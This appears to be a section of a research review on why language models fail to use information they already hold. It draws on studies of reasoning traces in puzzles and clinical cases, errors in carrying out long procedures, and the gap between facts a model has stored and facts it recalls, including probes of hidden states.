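*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the judges' opinions with exact checks, using three tasks in which a program can work out what is still possible. In ZebraLogic, clues determine who lives in which house and what each person owns or likes. In the 24 Game, the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. PlanBench requires a sequence of actions, such as moving blocks from one arrangement to another.

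A language model labels each step of a trace with one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, checking a result or rejecting it. It also rewrites each step in a standard form, so two wordings of the same fact match. A program then builds a tree from these labels. A new result goes under the result it depends on, an assumption opens a branch, and a rejection closes one.

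The program checks whether a derived fact follows from what the model has established, whether a correct solution is still reachable from a given point in the tree, and whether a complete answer is correct. In one 24 Game trace with the numbers 1, 7, 8 and 12, the model tried 12 × 2, found no way to make 2 and moved on. The program marks this as abandoning a viable branch, because 8 − 7 + 1 = 2. The checks are exact, but they depend on the labels, which matched the reference labels on at least 89% of steps under a tolerant standard.

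Li and colleagues applied the method to 11,718 traces from Qwen3-8B. They counted a trace as failing if its answer was wrong or it ran out of tokens, and looked for failing traces that had held a complete correct solution:

| | ZebraLogic | 24 Game | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing traces that held a correct solution | 17.3% | 30.8% | 14.8% |
| Share of their tokens written after it | 18% | 64% | 51% |
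| Ended with a wrong answer | 13.4% | 54.3% | 77.2% |
| Ran out of tokens | 67.2% | 34.1% | 0.7% |
| Ended another way | 19.4% | 11.6% | 22.1% |

These traces are some of the clearest evidence that a model can fail to use information it already holds, because a program confirmed that the whole solution was there. But they are a minority, since 82% of failing traces across the three tasks never contained a correct solution. The count of these traces may also be slightly too high, because the tree can connect steps that the model wrote far apart and never combined itself.

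The model labelled a correct solution wrong in under 1% of cases. In a 24 Game trace with 4, 6, 10 and 11, it found (4 × 6) × (11 − 10), wrote that the expression was valid, and then abandoned it to try other combinations with 11 + 10. In other traces, the model moved on without checking the solution, and the text doesn't show whether it had recognised the solution as correct. A probe for correct intermediate answers, like the one Zhang and colleagues trained, could help determine whether it had.

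Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, saw similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On easy puzzles, the model often found the solution early and then explored wrong alternatives. On harder puzzles, correct solutions appeared late or not at all, so losing a solution already found can't explain most of the failures on those puzzles.

### Invalid steps cost more than abandoned branches

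Losing a correct solution is only one way a trace can fail. Li and colleagues calculated odds ratios to see which failures are associated with wrong answers. A ratio of 1 means that traces with a given failure are no more likely to end in a wrong answer than other traces of the same length on the same task. They also compared attempts at the same problem to remove differences in difficulty between problems.

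| Failure | Odds ratio, all problems | Odds ratio, same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving something the established results don't permit | 2.90 | 4.57 |
| Recording the wrong outcome of a check | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| Abandoning a branch that could still succeed | 1.07 | 0.83 |
| Abandoning an achievable subgoal | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| Moving on from a complete correct solution | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Invalid derivations are more common in wrong answers than in correct ones, and the difference is larger when comparing answers to the same problem. In the 24 Game, 65% of wrong answers depended on at least one invalid derivation, compared with 1% of correct answers. The model's later checks seldom caught these errors. The first check caught 5% of invalid derivations on ZebraLogic, 24% in the 24 Game and 31% on PlanBench, and the model never checked many others.

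The main effect of abandoning a viable branch was to use more tokens. The model typically spent about a fifth of the trace elsewhere before it returned to the branch or the trace ended. It returned to 71% of abandoned branches in the 24 Game, 43% on ZebraLogic and 22% on PlanBench, and it could also reach the answer by another route. Half of the switching words in these traces came when the model left a branch that could no longer succeed, which would help explain why penalizing these words brings only modest gains.

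The ratio of 0.08 doesn't mean that moving on from a correct solution is harmless, because only traces that reach a correct solution can move on from one, and those traces usually end correctly. A fair comparison would include only traces that reached a correct solution, to see whether those that moved on failed more often.

The result for abandoned branches is also less certain than the one for invalid steps. Human annotators confirmed only 32% of the abandonments they reviewed, compared with 78% of the unsupported deductions. Annotators often couldn't tell from the text whether a branch was still viable, so some of the rejected cases may be real. But if many were false alarms, they would pull the odds ratio towards 1 and understate the harm.

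Invalid derivations can themselves be failures to use available information. In about three quarters of them, the model broke a constraint it had established within the previous ten steps. In one ZebraLogic trace, it wrote that Bob is not in house 5 and put him there four steps later. In a 24 Game trace with 4, 6, 8 and 10, it calculated 6 / (10 − 8) = 3 and then 8 × 3 = 24, using the 8 twice. In its next check, it flagged the unused 4 but not the repeated 8. In these cases, the model failed to use a fact in its own recent text that the answer depended on, rather than losing a finished answer.

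These results all come from one family of models on puzzles with exact rules. In a smaller comparison of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, the 8-billion model made invalid derivations less often than the 1.7-billion model, but the 32-billion model brought no further improvement. All three abandoned viable branches at about the same rate.

### Diagnoses that never reach the answer

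A trace can also state an answer and then not end. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) studied this with a version of Gemma 4 31B that they had adapted to maternal and child health. They gave it 434 short clinical cases and allowed 3,000 tokens for the reasoning and the diagnosis. The model failed to give a usable answer in 93 cases after supervised training, and in 94 when tested again after reinforcement learning.

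The researchers wrote fixed rules to find the last sentence in which the model chose a diagnosis, such as one beginning "let's go with". The rules found a choice in 75 of the failed traces from each version of the model. The researchers then closed the reasoning and gave the model up to 512 tokens to answer. It repeated the stated diagnosis in 58 of the 75 cases before reinforcement learning and 67 of the 75 after it.

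This is close to continuing a failed trace with room for only the final answer. It shows that the model had usually settled on an answer before the cut, but not that the answer was right. An automatic evaluator accepted 42 of the 75 stated diagnoses from the first version and 41 of the 75 from the second, so fewer than half of the failures contained a correct diagnosis that the rules could find.

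The short continuation sometimes improved the answer and sometimes made it worse. In one case, the model had chosen juvenile idiopathic arthritis but then correctly answered osteosarcoma. In another, it had chosen postpartum haemorrhage due to coagulopathy, a clotting disorder, but its answer left out the cause, and the evaluator rejected it.

These traces almost always failed because they never reached a final answer, not because the model changed its mind. After reinforcement learning, 92 of the 94 failed traces ran into the token limit, and the other two ended in a loop of repeated text. The limit only partly explains the failures. In 59 of the 94, the model had already chosen the same diagnosis twice but didn't stop to report it. In a separate run with a higher limit, only 17 of 204 traces that were still unanswered after 3,000 tokens gave a usable answer by 4,096. When the correct diagnosis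 is already in the text, the model is failing to use information it has, but the failure is shallow because asking for the answer usually fixes it.

### Errors in following a given plan

An invalid step in a puzzle could mean that the model misunderstood the rules or chose a bad strategy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed both possibilities by supplying the knowledge and the plan. Their prompt included a dictionary assigning each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result.

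The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters and answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

Small error rates add up quickly over a long task. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and the model never corrects itself, the chance of completing a task without error falls to s after

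H = ln s / ln p

steps. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. Falling to 50% within 15 turns implies an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn, well below the near-perfect first turn. The models therefore got worse as they went on.

A longer text is harder to process, but the models' own mistakes also lowered accuracy. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model added the right amount to the previous total, so an earlier error didn't automatically make the next answer wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was correct, but they too got worse when some were wrong. The researchers suggest that a model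 trained to predict likely text continues a series of errors with more errors.

Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the conversation kept only the answers from earlier turns, without the reasoning, and the new reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. The result therefore doesn't show that a reasoning model can ignore a mistake within a single trace, where the faulty text remains in its context. Ordinary chain of thought didn't protect Gemma 3 models, which still did worse when the researchers put faulty worked steps into the conversation history.

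When the researchers tested the parts of the task separately, the models could look up numbers or add two numbers almost perfectly over long runs. Their accuracy declined slowly when they kept a running total of numbers given to them directly, and they did worst when they also had to look up the numbers. The models had the facts and the individual skills, but couldn't combine them reliably for long.

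Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, and the models still failed at about the same number of disks as without it. The researchers took this as a sign that the models are limited in following logical steps. Occasional slips could also explain the result. Ten disks require at least 1,023 moves, so a model that made each move correctly 99.9% of the time would finish without error in only 36% of attempts. Sinha and colleagues argue that such failures reflect unreliable execution rather than an inability to reason.

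Length can't explain every failure in those puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Nobody had given it a procedure for that puzzle, so it may not have known one.

Models can follow a plan for many more steps when they reason in writing. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add even four dictionary values in one turn without written reasoning, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could add more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,000. The exact limits are out of date, but the gap shows that failing a long procedure is weak evidence of whether a model knows the procedure.

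Whether an execution error counts as non-use depends on its cause. If the model adds the value of the wrong word, or starts from an old total, the right number was in the prompt and the model didn't use it. This resembles the binding failures Karim and colleagues studied. If the model has both numbers right but adds them wrongly, the correct new total may never have existed in the prompt or the model, and the error is better described as a lapse in an ability that usually works. Sinha and colleagues didn't sort the wrong totals by cause. Researchers could do this by comparing each wrong total with those that a wrong lookup or an outdated total would produce. They would need a much shorter dictionary, because with 100 words an arbitrary error would often match the value of some other word by chance.

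## Missing facts and facts the model fails to recall

Questions about facts make it easier to tell whether a model ever held the right answer. Nobody can work out from the question alone who played bass in the Scottish band Love and Money. If a model reliably names Bobby Paterson in a context that doesn't mention him, it must have stored the fact during training, unless it guessed or pieced the answer together from other facts. If it then gets the bassist wrong when asked directly, it has failed to use information it holds.

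### Ignorance and error

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters six attempts at each trivia question. If no attempt was correct, they attributed the failure to ignorance. If all six were correct, they assumed the model knew the answer and asked again with a different prompt. The new prompts ranged from a mild request for accuracy to a series of wrong examples. The models got 4% to 24% of these known answers wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. Even with the mild request, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

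Adding an instruction to answer factually corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on questions whose answers the model knew, but at most 3.2% of the errors on questions whose answers it didn't know. The study's design makes some of this difference expected, because a model that has just been right six times out of six will probably be right again under a slightly different prompt. The researchers also left out questions that a model got right only some of the time, where ignorance and error are hardest to tell apart.

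Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, looked for the same distinction in hidden states. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe trained to detect errors to choose one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of error. One of these types covers questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but the right one at least once.

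### Testing whether a model has stored a fact

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) applied the behavioural approach to much stronger models. They tested 13: four from Google's Gemini series, four from its open Gemma 3 series and five from OpenAI, including GPT-5.2. Their 2,150 facts come from Wikipedia, and each links two things named in the source text, such as a band and its bassist. The answer to a direct question is the thing named later in the text, and the answer to a reverse question is the one named earlier.

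To test whether a model had stored ("encoded") a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. In one task the model had to continue the text, and in another it had to answer a direct question at the end of it. The model could not think first, since it might then have worked the fact out. The researchers drew eight responses per task, had another language model grade them, and calculated

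g(q) = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses)

A model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of these two tasks. It knows the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four of the plain questions, which consist of a direct and a reverse question in two wordings each. The models answered the plain questions once without thinking and once with it. (For models without training in long reasoning, the researchers prompted for a chain of thought.) The combinations give five profiles:

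| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They still failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without thinking, and 11% to 12% with thinking. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors and a larger share of the errors of stronger models.

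Increasing model size mainly improved the storage of facts. Encoding failures fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter version. Recall failures grew as a share of errors and reached 33% of all facts with thinking and 40% without it.

The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a model needs to pass only one of two tasks to count as encoding a fact, but all four of the others to count as knowing it. If a model passed each of the six tasks 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would count as encoding 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but knowing only 66% (0.9⁴). The real distortion is smaller, because results on the same fact are not independent, but it could still be large.

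A fairer comparison uses only direct questions, since both storage tasks also ask for the later item. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded on these questions, and with thinking it recalled about 95%. The gap on direct questions is therefore closer to 17% of encoded facts without thinking and 5% with thinking.

The Wikipedia text might also help a model guess, since it averages 116 words and can narrow the answer down considerably. However, Gemma 3 1B had the same text and failed on 85% of the facts, so the text rarely reveals the answer, though a larger model could infer more from it. The high storage rates also apply only to facts from Wikipedia, which developers probably favour as training data. For less documented facts, missing information is likely to be a much more common cause of error.

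### Rare facts and reversed questions

If a model recalls a fact most easily in the form in which it learned it, it should have the most trouble with rare facts and reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. For the strongest models, limited capacity now looks like the wrong explanation for errors on rare facts, at least on Wikipedia, though it was the main explanation in earlier research.

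Reverse questions were harder for 12 of the 13 models. GPT-5 recalled 74% of its encoded facts when the question ran in reverse, 9 percentage points less than in the direct form. But when the models could choose from four answers, none did clearly worse on reverse questions, and nine did better. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions and that their only difficulty is producing the answer.

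That conclusion depends on the wrong options being equally plausible in both directions, and in the published example they aren't. The reverse question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again. A model can rule out that option without any information about Paterson.

### What thinking recovers

In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts it hadn't encoded. This gap would be expected if thinking helps a model find stored facts. It could also arise if thinking helps a model infer facts, because a model that hasn't stored a fact probably also lacks the related facts it would need to infer it.

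When the models trained to reason were allowed to think, the number of questions they got right nearly every time rose, which luckier sampling can't explain. If thinking only made the answers more varied, a question that a model always got wrong might come out right in two attempts out of eight, but the number it got right nearly every time would not rise. With step-by-step prompting, Gemma 3 produced at least one right answer on more questions but was consistently right on fewer.

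Recalling a single fact requires no derivation, so it is not obvious what written reasoning contributes. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. On questions about authors, spouses and similar relations, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the extra length itself must matter, presumably because the model does more computation before it answers.

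Real thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% in a related experiment, so filler seems to provide most of the gain on a single attempt. Over many attempts, no length of filler matched real thinking. The researchers therefore extracted the facts that the model had recalled in its reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with thinking turned off. This worked better than filler of similar length. For example, the model correctly named the tenth king of Nepal when the context listed the other nine.

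Models may not fully use this ability by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models reasoned better when recalling facts if a prompt told them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. Reinforcement learning improved their recall.

### Right answers that the model never gives

A model may fail to generate some facts it has stored even after a thousand attempts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They measured knowledge as K, the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher. They compared three external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities, with an internal score from a linear probe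 on its hidden states. The external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. Pairing each of the two right candidate answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Generation probability ranked three of them correctly, the true-or-false question five, and the probe all eight. Across all models and relations, K was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

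On 56% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 sampled answers was correct. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one on 9% of all questions. The figure was 7.2% when they also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

Chance could explain some of these cases. The 9% is about one in six of the questions on which every sample was wrong, and a random ranking would put the right answer first that often if there were only five wrong candidates. A thousand samples probably contain more than five different wrong answers for most questions, though the Volvo question had only four. The added answer might also stand out for reasons unrelated to the fact, such as a Polish author's name next to a Polish title. Researchers could check this by instead adding an answer that is correct for a different question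 about the same relation and counting how often the probe ranks it first.

The probe's training data makes the result harder to dismiss. The correct examples were the model's most probable answers, and the wrong examples came from more random sampling. A probe that had only learned to recognise likely answers would have given a very low rank to an answer the model almost never produces.

Still, the probe is weak at identifying correct answers. Taking the model's most likely tokens gave the right answer on 21.2% of questions, and using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. The samples included a right answer on 44.3% of questions, so the probe picked a wrong one on almost half of those. Adding the correct answer to the samples whenever it was missing would have raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%.

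In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know answers they fail to produce. Instead of using a probe, they started the model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. Across 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers have at least two tokens. But the first token is also a hint, so a model that knows only that the answer is an Olympic host city can turn "P" into "Paris".

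The researchers separated the effect of the hint from stored knowledge by comparing the right start with a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and to which the model gave about the same probability. Four models continued the right start with more confidence in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance is 50%. This preference is clear but modest, so hints probably account for many of the corrected errors. When the researchers searched for a good start without using the right answer, the gains were small, because the model was usually even more confident after its own wrong start. This suggests that competition is one cause of recall failure, much like the competing words in the experiments of Karim and colleagues.

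### The objection that hidden states reflect recall, not truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored associations, not whether its answer is true. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago are often mentioned together. It uses the same association to produce the correct statement that he studied there.

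They tested this on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B by blocking attention to the subject's name and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, and otherwise unassociated. They then trained detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers:

| AUROC of the signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
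|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The objection is largely right about error detection. Monthly page views for the subject detect unassociated errors almost as well as a probe does, without any access to the model. These errors make up 84% of Llama's total, so a detector that performs well on the full set mostly detects that the model has little stored about the subject. Its success is therefore evidence that the model lacks the information, which is the opposite of what claims about hidden knowledge require.

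Cheang and colleagues' finding is less damaging to the results from *Inside-Out*, because they tried to tell right answers from wrong ones across different questions, whereas the *Inside-Out* probe ranks candidates for a single question. Those candidates all share a subject, so the probe can't separate them by how well the model recalls it. The probe could still favour the candidate most strongly associated with the subject, and would then rank Chicago above Honolulu. But if it ranks first a correct answer that the model almost never gives, it has found an association that the output doesn't express, which would be unused information. The score of 0.69 on Llama's associated errors is also consistent with a weak signal of truth.

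### From facts to reasoning

These results apply only partly to multi-step problems, because the model probably never stored the answer to a new problem. It may have learned how to multiply a number of eggs by a price, but it has to work out Janet's $18 when it reads the question. The Wikipedia test also has no good equivalent for these problems. In that test, the text before a missing name doesn't contain the fact, so the model has to supply it. The first half of a worked solution already includes part of the calculation, so finishing it correctly shows that the model can do the remaining steps, but not that it had stored the result.

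Recognising a right answer is also weaker evidence of prior knowledge in reasoning than in recall. A model needs some stored link between Bobby Paterson and the band to accept him as the bassist, but it can confirm that 17 and 23 are the factors of 391 by multiplying them, which is much easier than finding them. So when a probe ranks the right solution to a problem above wrong ones, it may be detecting a check the model did after reading the candidate, which wouldn't show what information the model held when it failed.

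In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested whether Qwen3-0.6B could recognise which of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from their premises. Half were valid, but the model answered "yes" every time, although an internal probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.887, but the "yes" score was always higher. Moving the cut-off for that difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For an 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008. Most of the information the probe detected was therefore also present in the output probabilities. A misplaced cut-off can't explain the *Inside-Out* gap, because that gap is based on rankings, which don't change when a constant is added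 to every score.

The researchers also described the moves of an ant on a grid and asked the 0.6-billion-parameter model whether the ant ended at a given position. The probe's AUROC was 0.70 with two or three moves but only 0.58 with four to six, even though the candidate position was in the prompt. The model is very small and wrote no reasoning, but one would expect this result if a multi-step answer is usually missing until the model computes it. Probes trained on facts are unlikely to show whether a model holds the answer in other tasks, because Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one kind of task was rarely better than output probabilities at detecting errors on another.

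When a chain of thought depends on a fact, failing to recall it can directly cause a reasoning error. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash stated while thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On questions about authors and spouses, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

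Harder questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces within each question. They plotted accuracy on traces with false facts against accuracy on traces without them, and took slopes of 0.84 and 0.86 as evidence that false facts do harm. But some of these accuracies come from as few as ten traces, and random error in the horizontal values can pull the slope below 1 even if false facts have no effect. The average difference within questions would be a better measure. If false facts do mislead the model, inserting the correct fact in the middle of a failed trace should fix it more often than inserting an unrelated true fact of the same length. If the model still fails a problem when given every necessary fact, that would suggest a failure of reasoning, like many of the capability gaps in mathematics.
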